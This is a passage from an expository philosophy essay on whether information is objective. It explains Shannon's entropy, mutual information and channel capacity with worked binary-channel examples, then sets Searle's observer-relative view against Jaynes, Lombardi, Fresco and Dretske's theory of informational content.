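# Is information objective? Shannon information, semantic content and the separation of signal from noise

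## What Shannon's theory measures

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much information a signal can carry, how far it can be compressed and how reliably it can be sent over an imperfect line. Its founding text is *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which Claude Shannon wrote while he was an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Physicists, biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have since adopted his measures. Philosophers instead became interested because people often speak of information as something that exists in the world, in tree rings or DNA, whether or not anyone reads it. Shannon's formulas seem to offer an objective way to measure it, though whether they do depends on what goes into them.

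Ordinary usage does little to settle what information is, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* show. Most people would accept that someone who gets the information that p thereby knows that p, which requires information to be true. But the same people see nothing odd in a secret service that spreads false information. The technical definitions in that entry also differ. Shannon's is based on probability, Andrey Kolmogorov's on computation (the length of the shortest program that outputs a string) and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's on truth.

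### A message chosen from a set

Shannon built on the work of two earlier engineers. Harry Nyquist gave a formula in 1924 for the speed at which a telegraph line could transmit what he called "intelligence", and in 1928 Ralph Hartley proposed the logarithm of the number of possible messages as the natural measure of information. Shannon's theory added the effects of noise and the statistics of the source.

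Shannon's model of a communication system has five parts. An information source produces the message. A transmitter, or encoder, turns the message into a signal that suits the channel. A telephone, for example, turns sound pressure into current, and a telegraph turns letters into dots, dashes and spaces. The channel is the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. A receiver, or decoder, reverses the transmitter's work and passes the message to the destination, which is a person or machine. Noise acts on the signal along the way. Weaver (1949) applied the scheme to conversation in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an interpretation of Shannon's work for a wider readership. The speaker's brain is the source, the voice is the transmitter, the air is the channel, the listener's ear and auditory nerve are the receiver, and the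 listener's brain is the destination.

The engineer designing such a system does not know which message will be sent, so the system has to work for any possible message. That is why Shannon, who granted that messages often have meaning, called their semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The relevant fact is that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. Weaver illustrated this with a set of two, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If these are the only possible messages, a relay that is either open or closed can signal which one was chosen, and the choice between them amounts to one bit.

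Weaver added that it is misleading to say that either message conveys a bit, because the bit measures the whole situation of choice. If a publisher transmits the same Bible letter by letter to a printer who has no copy and could have received any other book, the publisher sends millions of bits. The text received is identical in both cases.

### Surprisal and entropy

When all the possible messages are equally likely, the amount of information is the logarithm of their number, measured in bits if the base is 2. Sixteen such messages give 4 bits, since $2^4 = 16$. The logarithm is convenient because it makes amounts of information add up. One relay has two settings and holds one bit, and three relays have eight joint settings and hold three bits.

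Messages are seldom equally likely, so the general theory starts from probabilities. The surprisal of an outcome $x$ is $-\log_2 p(x)$. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a chance of one in eight has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the outcomes:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the letters were equally likely, each would need 2 binary digits, but the entropy here is only 1.75 bits per letter. An engineer can reach that average exactly by coding A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which gives the more common letters shorter codes.

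Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only his entropy formula meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it gives the same total when someone breaks one choice into two successive ones. But he wrote that the real justification lay in what followed from the definition. The main consequence is that, when $N$ is large, nearly all the probability falls on about $2^{HN}$ of the strings of $N$ symbols that a source could emit, so about $HN$ binary digits are enough to label any likely string. The entropy $H$ is therefore the number of binary digits needed per symbol, and nobody can compress the source further without losing some of its likely messages.

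### A line that flips one bit in nine

Shannon distinguished noise from distortion. Distortion always changes a given signal in the same way, so the receiver can undo it as long as no two signals come out alike. Noise can change the same signal differently each time, and Shannon treated it as a chance variable. If a line disturbs each symbol independently, the noise is completely described by a table of conditional probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of receiving $y$ when $x$ is sent.

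Suppose a line carries binary digits one at a time and flips each with probability 11%. A fair coin decides the input $X$, and the output is $Y$. $X$ has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does $Y$, because zeros and ones come out equally often. How much of the bit in $Y$ is information about $X$?

It is tempting to answer 0.89, since 89% of the digits arrive intact. Shannon warned against this with a line that carries 1,000 digits a second and flips 1% of them. The rate is 919 bits a second, where simple subtraction would give 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. At a flip rate of 50% half the digits would still be right by luck, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The proper deduction is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who has seen $Y$. That is the conditional entropy, which Shannon called the equivocation:

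$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x \mid y)$$

On the 11% line, someone who receives a 0 should give probability 0.89 to a 0 having gone in and 0.11 to a 1. The remaining uncertainty is $0.89 \times 0.168 + 0.11 \times 3.184$, which comes to 0.4999 bit. Subtracting it from the original bit gives the mutual information, 0.5001 bit. Lecture notes such as Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Transmission of Information*, use the compact form that comes first here, and the other two follow from it:

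$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The last expression starts from the output. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the output when the input is known. This uncertainty comes from the flips and is again about 0.5 bits. The received digit therefore has 1 bit of entropy, about half from the flips and half from the source.

Shannon also gave the missing half bit a practical interpretation. Suppose an observer or automatic device can see both ends of the line and sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. The second line needs a capacity of at least $H(X \mid Y)$, which here is the half bit per digit needed to report where the flips occurred.

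The half bit is an average over two cases. LNTwww's *Channel coding theorem and channel capacity*, a tutorial from the Technical University of Munich, writes mutual information as an average of $\log_2 [\,p(y \mid x)/p(y)\,]$ over all pairs of input and output. When the digit arrives intact, that term is $\log_2(0.89/0.5)$, or 0.83 bit. When the line has flipped it, the term is $\log_2(0.11/0.5)$, or −2.18 bits, because the receiver now expects the wrong digit and is worse off than before looking. A misleading signal enters the calculation only as a negative term like this one. Weighted by 0.89 and 0.11, the two terms add up to 0.50 bit.

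### Capacity and the limits of processing

The half-bit figure depends on the source as well as the line, so it would change if the coin at the sending end came up 0 nine times in ten while the line stayed the same.

| Quantity, in bits per digit | Fair source | Source with 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sent, $H(X)$ | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| Entropy received, $H(Y)$ | 1.000 | 0.697 |
| Part that the flips account for, $H(Y \mid X)$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
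| Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$ | 0.500 | 0.197 |

To get a figure for the line alone, Shannon took the maximum over every possible source:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

This is the channel capacity. For a line that flips digits symmetrically with probability $\varepsilon$, a fair source achieves the capacity, $C = 1 - H(\varepsilon)$, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. The 11% line has a capacity of half a bit, and LNTwww gives 0.531 for a line that flips 10% of digits.

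The definition matters because of Shannon's best-known theorem. Until 1948, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, most scientists believed that keeping the chance of error below a fixed level meant repeating each digit more times as messages got longer. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some codes make errors as rare as one likes, provided the sender encodes long enough blocks at a time, and that no codes can do this above capacity. On the 11% line, two transmitted digits for each message digit are in principle just enough.

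A further result limits what anyone can do with the signal after it arrives. Let $Z$ be the outcome of any operation on $Y$, with no separate access to $X$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

This is the data processing inequality. Lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, derive it by expanding the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two different orders:

$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

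For someone who already knows $Y$, learning $Z$ adds nothing about $X$, so the last term is zero. Since $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, the inequality follows. Shannon had already stated the result in an appendix, including for operations that involve chance. Sending the output of the 11% line through a second identical line raises the flip rate to 19.6% and leaves only 0.29 bit per digit.

A decoder that corrects errors uses only what the encoder put into the signal. Shannon described a code, based on a method of Richard Hamming's, for a channel that corrupts at most one digit in each block of seven. Four of the seven digits carry the message and the other three are checks. The receiver repeats the three checks, and the results, read as a binary number, give the position of any wrong digit.

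Processing can still be very useful. A good decoder discards the half of the received string that comes from the flips and puts the rest into a usable form. But it cannot increase the amount of information about $X$, and that amount exists only once someone has said what $X$ is.

### Noise needs a named source

In the right-hand column of the table, the entropy is 0.469 bit at the input and 0.697 bit at the output, so the noise has increased it. Weaver noted that if greater uncertainty means more information, noise seems beneficial. He answered that some of the received information is "spurious" and has to be subtracted, which here means taking 0.500 from 0.697. He called uncertainty from the sender's freedom of choice desirable and uncertainty from errors undesirable.

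Those words describe what the sender wants. Nothing in the received string marks one part of it as spurious. Suppose a technician wants to study the line's faults. The source of interest is now the sequence of flips, which has an entropy of half a bit per digit. If the technician sends only zeros, every 1 received is a flip, and the received string carries the full half bit per digit about the faults. If instead the line is carrying a customer's fair coin tosses, which the technician cannot see, a received 1 may be a customer's 1 that arrived intact or a customer's 0 that the line flipped. The received digits are then statistically independent of the flips and carry zero bits about the faults. For the technician, the customer's message is noise equivalent to a flip rate of 50%, the worst possible.

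The wire and its 11% fault rate are the same for the customer and the technician, but the two choose different variables for $X$. We can tell from the table $p(y \mid x)$ how much of the output is noise only after someone has chosen $X$.

One might still hope to tell signal from noise by its texture, noise being irregular and signals orderly. Shannon's results count against this. He showed that a channel of bandwidth $W$ with average signal power $P$, where the noise is thermal noise of power $N$, has a capacity of

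$$C = W\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

A channel with a bandwidth of 4 kilohertz and a signal fifteen times as powerful as the noise can reliably carry at most 16,000 bits a second. To approach this limit, the sender has to transmit signals whose statistics approximate those of white noise, the most random kind of signal for a given power. In Shannon's scheme, sender and receiver both hold a list of white noise samples, one for each possible message, and the receiver looks for the sample closest to what arrived. Someone without the list would find only noise on the line. An outsider can still find regularities in less efficient signals, but fewer remain as the code improves.

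### What the formulas take as given

Shannon acknowledged that how we describe a source is partly a matter of choice. A machine that prints the digits of π involves no chance, so its entropy is zero. It needs no channel, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits. If computing them there is impractical, Shannon added, engineers are free to disregard part or even all of what they know about the source's statistics. An engineer who ignores all of it and treats the digits as random will allow 3.32 bits for each one.

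English works the same way. An engineer who knows only that a text uses 26 letters and a space needs 4.75 binary digits per character. Shannon estimated that using the statistics of English over stretches of about eight letters cuts this roughly in half. Both figures are correct for the same text, each for a system with that level of knowledge.

Observed frequencies constrain the choice of probabilities. Shannon mostly assumed ergodic sources, meaning that the frequencies in one sufficiently long sample approach the probabilities of the source. Weaver called such a source a poll-taker's dream, since two people who sample it in different ways will come to agree. Someone who keeps betting against the frequencies of English letters will eventually lose. But frequencies belong to a collection, and somebody has to decide whether the collection is all English prose, all telegrams or one customer's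 telegrams.

For continuous quantities such as a length or a voltage, Shannon said that entropy measures randomness only relative to the coordinates in use. Expressing a length in millimetres instead of metres adds almost 10 bits to its entropy, and in some units the entropy can be negative. Mutual information stays the same because it is the difference between two entropies that shift by the same amount. This supports the view that objective information lies in relations between things. But a continuous source has no finite rate until someone specifies how much error is tolerable, since exact reproduction would take infinitely many digits. For speech and music, Shannon wrote, the structure of the ear and brain implicitly sets that standard. The philosopher John Searle's view that information is observer-relative starts from this general kind of dependence.

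Shannon's formulas also leave out meaning. Weaver divided the study of communication into the technical problem of how accurately people can transmit symbols, the semantic problem of how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem of how far the meaning changes the receiver's conduct. Shannon's theory applies directly only to the technical problem. Weaver thought it reached further, and part of his case is solid, because a reader can use only the distinctions that survive transmission, so limits on transmission also limit understanding. The rest of his case was speculative. He suggested that people were now ready, perhaps for the first time, "for a real theory of meaning", and he imagined adding a "semantic receiver" and "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram, but he defined no quantity for either.

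Later writers have mostly kept the problems separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* distinguishes the surprise value of a signal from the information that the message itself carries, and Shannon's theory covers only the first. Isaac (2018), in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, calls it "lore" that the theory offers no means of analysing content, and traces this view to Shannon's remark about the engineering problem.

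A line that inverts every digit shows the gap between a quantity of information and its content. LNTwww rightly treats such a line as equivalent to a perfect one, since the receiver has only to swap zeros and ones. Suppose a weather station uses this line to send 1 for rain and 0 for dry, each equally likely. A forecaster who knows about the inversion is right every day and one who doesn't is wrong every day, but for both the mutual information between the weather and the received digit is exactly 1 bit. The measure is also symmetric, $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$, whereas a report is about the weather and not the other way round. Calling one of those digits a false report requires something besides the probabilities. Shannon's theory therefore leaves open what fixes the source and its probabilities, and what could turn a quantity of information into content.

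## The view that information depends on an observer

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that a signal is informative only because of a conscious mind. On his view, a world without minds would still contain voltages, tree rings and strands of DNA, along with all the regularities that link them to other things, but it would contain no information.

### Mountains and money

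Searle distinguished observer-independent features of the world, which would exist even if nobody had any attitude towards them, from observer-relative features, which would not. Mountains and molecules are examples of the first kind, and money and marriage of the second. Ned O'Gorman's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) takes these examples from Searle's 2014 review of Floridi's book *The 4th Revolution*. Searle classed information as observer-relative.

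Quillette (2025) quotes his example of a five-dollar bill. The bill's mass and chemistry don't depend on what anyone thinks, but it is a five-dollar bill only because people maintain the institution of money, and no chemical analysis would reveal its value. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer rises with the heat whether or not anyone is near, but the thermometer reads 20 degrees only because people marked a scale on the glass and know how to use it.

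Claims about observer-relative things can still be objectively true or false, because Searle separated the way a thing exists from the kind of claim people can make about it. The bill's value exists only because people accept it, yet anyone who says the bill is worth fifty dollars is wrong. Showing that people can measure information exactly and all get the same figure therefore does not refute Searle, since accountants can do the same with money.

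Searle made one exception, for conscious thought. In the letters that followed his review, printed in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the word "information" is systematically ambiguous. The information in a conscious thought is observer-independent, because the thinker needs no outside interpreter. Books, computers and temperature gauges have information only derivatively, from the minds that use them. In both cases, he concluded, "all information is dependent on conscious minds". The philosopher McGinn (2014) wrote in to support him and called the two kinds intrinsic and projected. Searle had already used the distinction in the same magazine against the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, telling them that a photodiode by itself knows nothing.

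### Chairs, walls and word processors

The fullest version of the argument, in Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), concerns computation. It starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a device that rewrites 0s and 1s according to rules. A physical computer contains voltages rather than digits, perhaps of 4 and 7 volts, which engineers have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s. But people can assign digits to the states of almost anything. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If everything computes, we learn nothing about brains from the claim that they compute.

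He expected that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the machine's states to cause one another in the right way. He thought this would not help, because somebody would still have to assign the digits. Carburettors are different because engineers define them by a physical effect.

Searle accepted that there are patterns in nature. A rock might be shaped like a chair, he argued, but nothing functions as a chair except relative to someone who uses it or regards it as one. Applied to information, the argument is that physics settles which states a signal can take and how they vary with other things, but the signal is information about something only if an agent takes its states to stand for that thing.

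If this is right, information outside minds cannot explain why anything happens. A causal explanation has to cite real features of the world, a rule Searle called the "causal reality constraint", according to the review of his book *Consciousness and Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For Searle, observer-relative information is not such a feature. We could describe a nail as using the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel, but that would not explain hammering.

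### Three choices behind a Shannon quantity

Anyone who computes one of Shannon's quantities has to decide which variables to use, how finely to divide them, what probabilities to assign, and which variable to treat as the source. These choices are necessary even though Shannon's quantities seem the best candidates for information that does not depend on an observer, since they have exact values and carry no meaning.

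The entropy of a roulette spin depends on how the 37 pockets are grouped into states, which can be done in about $5 \times 10^{31}$ ways. Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2015), in *What is Shannon information?*, point out that the wheel has 37 states for someone who cares about the number and 3 for someone who cares about the colour. With 18 red pockets, 18 black and a green zero, a spin has an entropy of 5.21 bits by number and 1.15 bits by colour.

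The same thing happens in physics, where entropy is supposed to be a property of matter. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) distinguishes the microstate of a gas, which is the position and velocity of every atom, from its thermodynamic state, which an experimenter specifies with a few quantities such as pressure and volume. The entropy is $S = k \log W$, where $W$ measures how many microstates are compatible with those quantities. Two experimenters who measure different quantities therefore put the same gas, atom for atom, into different classes of microstates and can assign it different entropies "without either being in error".

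Jaynes illustrated this with an invented chemistry. Removing the partition between equal volumes of two different gases raises the entropy by $nR \ln 2$, where $n$ is the number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant. If both sides hold the same gas, the entropy does not change. Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds that differ only in whether they dissolve in Whifnium, an undiscovered element, and that by chance one side holds only the soluble kind and the other only the insoluble kind. A chemist today would say that mixing them leaves the entropy unchanged, but a later chemist who had Whifnium would say that it rises by $nR \ln 2$.

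The later chemist could also use this knowledge to get work from the gas. A piston made of Whifnium would let the soluble argon through and hold back the other kind, whose pressure would push the piston. With half a mole of each at 25 °C, this could yield up to about 860 joules. Today's chemist would see ordinary argon turning heat into work with no other change, which would appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

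Experimenters can choose their variables but not the consequences of that choice. Jaynes held that an entropy obeys the second law only if the chosen variables have reproducible relations to one another and nobody manipulates a variable outside the set. This dependence differs from the one Searle had in mind, because Jaynes's entropy is relative to what somebody can measure and control, and the piston would lift its weight with nobody there.

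### The same digit with signal and noise exchanged

The choice of source is easiest to see on the line that flips 11% of its digits. Let $X$ be the digit sent, and let $F$ be 1 when the line flips it and 0 when it does not. The received digit is

$$Y = X \oplus F$$

where $\oplus$ is addition with $1 + 1 = 0$. If the sender transmits 01101 and the line flips only the third digit, 01001 comes out. Any two of the sent string, the received string and the string of flips determine the third, and the equation treats $X$ and $F$ exactly alike.

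An engineer who wants to know $F$ need not send only zeros, like the technician who studied the line's faults. She can transmit random digits, as long as she keeps a record of them, and each received digit then tells her whether the line flipped it. With fair random digits, the one bit of entropy in $Y$ divides as follows:

$$H(Y) = I(X;Y) + I(F;Y \mid X) = 0.5001 + 0.4999$$

The customer's signal is the 0.5001 bit. The engineer learns only the 0.4999 bit that the customer has to subtract as noise, and she learns nothing new from the customer's part. The two parts are nearly equal only because the flip rate is 11%. At 1%, the customer's part would be 0.92 bit and the engineer's 0.08 bit.

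What someone learns from the digit also depends on what they knew before it arrived:

| Wants to know | Already knows | Learns from one received digit |
|---|---|---|
| The digit sent | Only the flip rate | 0.5001 bit |
| Whether the line flipped it | The digit sent | 0.4999 bit |
| Whether the line flipped it | Only the flip rate | 0 bits |
| The digit sent | Whether the line flipped it | 1 bit |

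This bears on an objection that Lombardi and colleagues raise against defining Shannon information as something that yields knowledge. They argue that noise, such as the hiss in a radio receiver, seems to be an obstacle to knowledge, and that it makes no sense to subtract an obstacle from an amount of knowledge. But the half bit that the customer subtracts as noise is knowledge for the engineer. Noise can therefore provide knowledge about something the listener did not ask about, though only to a listener with a record of what was sent.

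### What the probabilities describe

These figures all depend on probabilities, and Shannon's mathematics does not settle what a probability is. If probabilities are frequencies, the 11% is the share of digits that the line flips in the long run. The mutual information is then about as independent of observers as a death rate, once someone has chosen which cases to count. That choice can matter a good deal. Suppose the line flips 1% of digits in dry weather and 31% in storms, and storms cover a third of the time. The overall rate is 11%, and someone who ignores the weather gets 0.50 bit from each digit. Someone who tracks the weather gets 0.65 bit on average, although both have the frequencies right.

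Others read the 11% as an objective chance, a tendency of the line to flip this particular digit, comparable to an atom's tendency to decay. On this reading, the figure depends on neither a collection nor an observer, but it may be useless for communication. If passing interference determines each flip, the chance of a flip is always 0 or 1 and the noise has zero entropy, even if no engineer could ever predict the flips. Similarly, a coin that has landed no longer has a one-half chance of being heads, but an engineer still needs one digit to transmit the result to someone who has not seen it.

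On the third reading, the 11% is somebody's degree of belief, and entropy measures that person's uncertainty. Two people with different background knowledge then get different amounts of information from the same digit, and both can be right. Lombardi and colleagues quote a 1957 engineering textbook that takes this view and measures information relative to "the whole body of knowledge possessed at the receiving end" beforehand.

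Even so, wrong beliefs about the line make a receiver's predictions worse. Suppose she is sure that the line flips only 1% of digits. She expects 0.92 bit of information per digit, but averaging $\log_2 [\,p(y \mid x)/p(y)\,]$ with her probabilities inside the logarithm and the real frequencies as weights gives 0.26 bit. If she thinks the line flips one digit in a thousand, the average is −0.10 bit, so she would predict the sent digits better by ignoring the line.

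Whether Searle is right about Shannon's quantities depends partly on how one interprets probability. The quantities depend on a believer if probabilities are degrees of belief, but not if they are chances. If probabilities are frequencies, the answer depends on whether choosing a collection of cases to count is enough to make a quantity observer-relative.

People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about whether any information has passed. Lombardi, Fortin and Vanni (2015), in *A Pluralist View about Information*, describe a source that sends signals to two receivers with no physical link between them. If each receiver is at the end of its own 11% line from a fair source, the mutual information between them is 0.29 bit, the same as for two such lines in a row. Those who tie information to knowledge say that there is a channel between the receivers, since anyone can learn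 about one by looking at the other. Those who think of information as something physical that travels, as many engineers do, say that none has passed between them. Lombardi and her co-authors conclude that both are legitimate interpretations of one formal concept. Both sides accept the 0.29 bit, so in this case, at least, they disagree only about how to use the word "information".

### Relative to a choice and still a fact

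The main reply to Searle is that a quantity can be relative to a choice without being subjective. Lombardi and colleagues compare information with velocity. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and neither requires an observer at the reference point. Lombardi and colleagues treat the choices behind a Shannon quantity like a reference frame. Evans makes a related proposal about physics in *Perspectival Objectivity*. He thinks it is easier to accept that facts depend on a perspective than that they depend on an observer.

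The reply works for correlations. Given the frequencies, every pair of variables has a definite mutual information for each way of dividing up their values. An engineer who picks one pair chooses which of these facts to compute but does not create it. Money would cease to exist if everyone forgot what banknotes were for, whereas the water level in a forgotten rain gauge would still vary with the rainfall. Searle can accept this, since he allowed that there are patterns in nature to discover, but he would add that a pattern is not yet information.

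The comparison with velocity has another weakness. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed from either frame to the other, whereas the colour of a roulette result can be worked out from its number but not the number from its colour. The pockets can also be grouped in so many ways that the existence of an entropy for any one grouping means little. Separating 3, 17 and 22 from the rest gives an entropy as objective as any other, but nobody has a reason to care about it. Physics sometimes supplies a reason to prefer one division, as when Jaynes required reproducible relations between variables. Otherwise the reason has to come from whatever uses the signal.

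Floridi also appealed to relations when he argued against Searle in The New York Review of Books that classifying everything as either relative or absolute is no longer adequate. He wrote that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism, but that some substances, such as sand, are never food. Semantic information, such as a train timetable, likewise needs both the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver.

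Searle's reply did not address the food example and instead attacked Floridi's larger claims. Floridi had said that he did not know whether the world in itself is informational, only that our conceptualization of it is. Searle answered that the claim is false of the world and trivially true of conceptualizations, because their purpose is to give information about the world. That seems right, but the food example deserved an answer. A berry nourishes a bird whatever anyone thinks about berries, so a thing can be relative to an organism without being relative to anybody's attitudes. Floridi's own example of information, a timetable, helps him less. It is much more like a banknote than a berry, since it works only because people have agreed on what the columns mean.

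### Agreement between investigators

The philosopher Nir Fresco accepts that the relevant information depends on minds but denies that this is a problem for science. In *Objective information, intersubjectivity, and Popper's three worlds* (2021), he borrows Karl Popper's idea that objectivity can consist in agreement between people who can check one another's results. Fresco argues that mind-dependent information can be objective in this sense, and that the sciences of mind and brain need nothing stronger. In *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity* (2021), he adds that informational descriptions can then be genuinely explanatory, a possibility that Searle's constraint on causal explanation rules out.

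Agreement between observers shows less than this suggests. Suppose two laboratories record from the same nerve cell while showing an animal lines of varying tilt and contrast. If both treat tilt as the source, they will compute the same mutual information, apart from sampling error. If both treat contrast as the source, they will also agree, but on a different figure. The laboratories can confirm each figure by checking one another's work, but this cannot show whether the cell's activity is about tilt or contrast.

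Fresco's other proposal is more promising. He suggests that it may be enough for information to depend on how normal receivers respond, much as some philosophers say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal viewers in ordinary light. The receiver's response then helps determine what the signal is about. His *Information in Explaining Cognition* (2022) similarly holds that natural information, such as the correlation between smoke and fire, exists in the environment, while the information in an animal's senses and expectations does not exist without a system that senses or thinks.

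Searle's argument is strongest on what a signal is about. On the weather station's inverted line, a received digit can be false only once something takes a 1 to mean rain. Searle further claims that this something must be a conscious agent, arguing in his 1990 address that without an outside interpreter only a pattern of events remains. That is plausible for the wall running WordStar, because nothing happens to the wall if the pattern fails to match. It is less obvious for an animal that eats or starves depending on whether its internal states match its surroundings. If that dependence is enough to make a state right or wrong, the state's content meets the test Searle applies to mountains, because it would exist whatever anyone thought about it.

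## The view that information is a correlation in nature

Fred Dretske, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, held that information is older than minds. In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he wanted to explain why some physical systems, mostly those with brains, can interpret and know things. Information could not help explain this if it existed only for an interpreter. So in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he described information as "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

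His examples include fingerprints on a gun, tracks in snow and the light of a distant star. These depend in some regular way on who held the gun, which animal passed and what the star is made of. Coincidence is not enough. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading would have been different if that room had been colder, regardless of the temperature in the other.

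### Dretske's definition

Dretske took from Shannon the idea that probabilities connect a signal with its source, but he thought Shannon's averages were the wrong quantity for his purpose. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, one saying that a grandmother has had a stroke and the other that a daughter is getting married. We cannot average what they report. He therefore defined the content of a single signal. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

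$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here $s$ is the source, $F$ is some condition it may be in, and $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second clause excludes anything the receiver could already be sure of. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there certainly is some.

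It follows that information is always true. Dretske said that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. It also follows that one signal carries many pieces of information. Any signal that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle.

A signal does not carry information about everything that happens to accompany its source. Suppose that every sphere in some region happens to be plastic. A nerve cell that responds to shape could carry the information that a thing is a sphere but not that it is plastic. Thoughts are selective in a similar way, since someone can believe that a man is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if he is both. Dretske concluded that even instruments such as thermometers have, to a small degree, the selectivity that makes thoughts distinctive.

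### Why the probability has to be 1

On the line that flips 11% of its digits, a received 1 makes it 89% likely that the sender transmitted a 1. The received digit therefore carries half a bit about the digit sent, but on Dretske's definition it never carries the information *that* the sender transmitted a 1.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 91% likely that something is $F$ and 91% likely that it is $G$, but only 82% likely that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together, which Dretske found unacceptable.

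A threshold below 1 also breaks what Dretske called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a digit passes through two lines in a row that each flip 11% of digits. Each line meets the threshold, because its output matches its input with a probability of 0.89. But the output of the second line matches the original digit with a probability of only 0.80, so it doesn't carry the information about that digit.

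Dretske's last reason for requiring a probability of 1 came from the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. Likewise, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets does not know before the draw that it will lose. Adding more tickets doesn't change this, so any probability threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

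The obvious objection is that hardly anything in the real world has a probability of 1. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the wires. Dretske replied that we measure information against a background of stable conditions, which he called channel conditions, and treat the probability that they fail as zero. If we counted every conceivable failure, everything would be noise, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if we counted the air in it. He admitted "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what belongs to the background. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the theory, Suppes still thought the demand for probability 1 was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's general plan.

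### The shell game

A different worry is that the variable $k$ makes the content of a signal depend on who receives it. Dretske illustrated this dependence with a game that *Is Information Out There?* (van den Herik, 2013) uses against him. A peanut lies under one of four shells. Someone turns over shell 3 and finds nothing.

Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and shell 3 turns out to be empty. A newcomer knew only that the peanut was under one of the four. Her uncertainty falls from $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so she learns about 0.42 bit. Another player had already seen that shells 1 and 2 were empty. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to zero, because the peanut must be under shell 4. Dretske accepted that, for the second player but not for the newcomer, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4.

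The game also shows why he did not want averages. For the newcomer, the mutual information between the peanut's place and the result of turning over shell 3 is 0.81 bit. But she learns 0.42 bit in the three cases out of four in which the shell is empty and 2 bits when the peanut is there, so no single result gives her 0.81 bit.

Dretske denied that $k$ makes information subjective. What the second player knew beforehand came from earlier signals, so we can apply the definition again to those signals, and so on back to signals that presuppose no knowledge. In the game, shell 1 gave her 0.42 bit, shell 2 gave 0.58 and shell 3 gave 1. These add up to the full 2 bits, and anyone else who had watched all three would have received the same information.

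But the regress is hard to finish. Someone who finds three shells empty can conclude that the peanut is under the fourth only if they know that there is exactly one peanut, that it is under one of the four shells and that nobody has moved it. Van den Herik adds that the first signals in the series would need to give a receiver who knew nothing a probability of 1, and that Dretske never showed how they could. He concludes that data exist independently of us but that information is always relative to an agent. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), knows of nobody who has worked out the regress in detail.

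Information is relative to $k$, what the receiver already knows, but this does not make it a matter of opinion. Velocity is also objective, although it is relative to a reference frame. If a peanut is under one of four shells and shells 1 and 2 are empty, then shell 3 being empty guarantees that the peanut is under shell 4, whether or not anybody is playing the game. However, $k$ makes the theory circular, because Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information and then used knowledge to define information.

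### Replacing knowledge with counterfactuals

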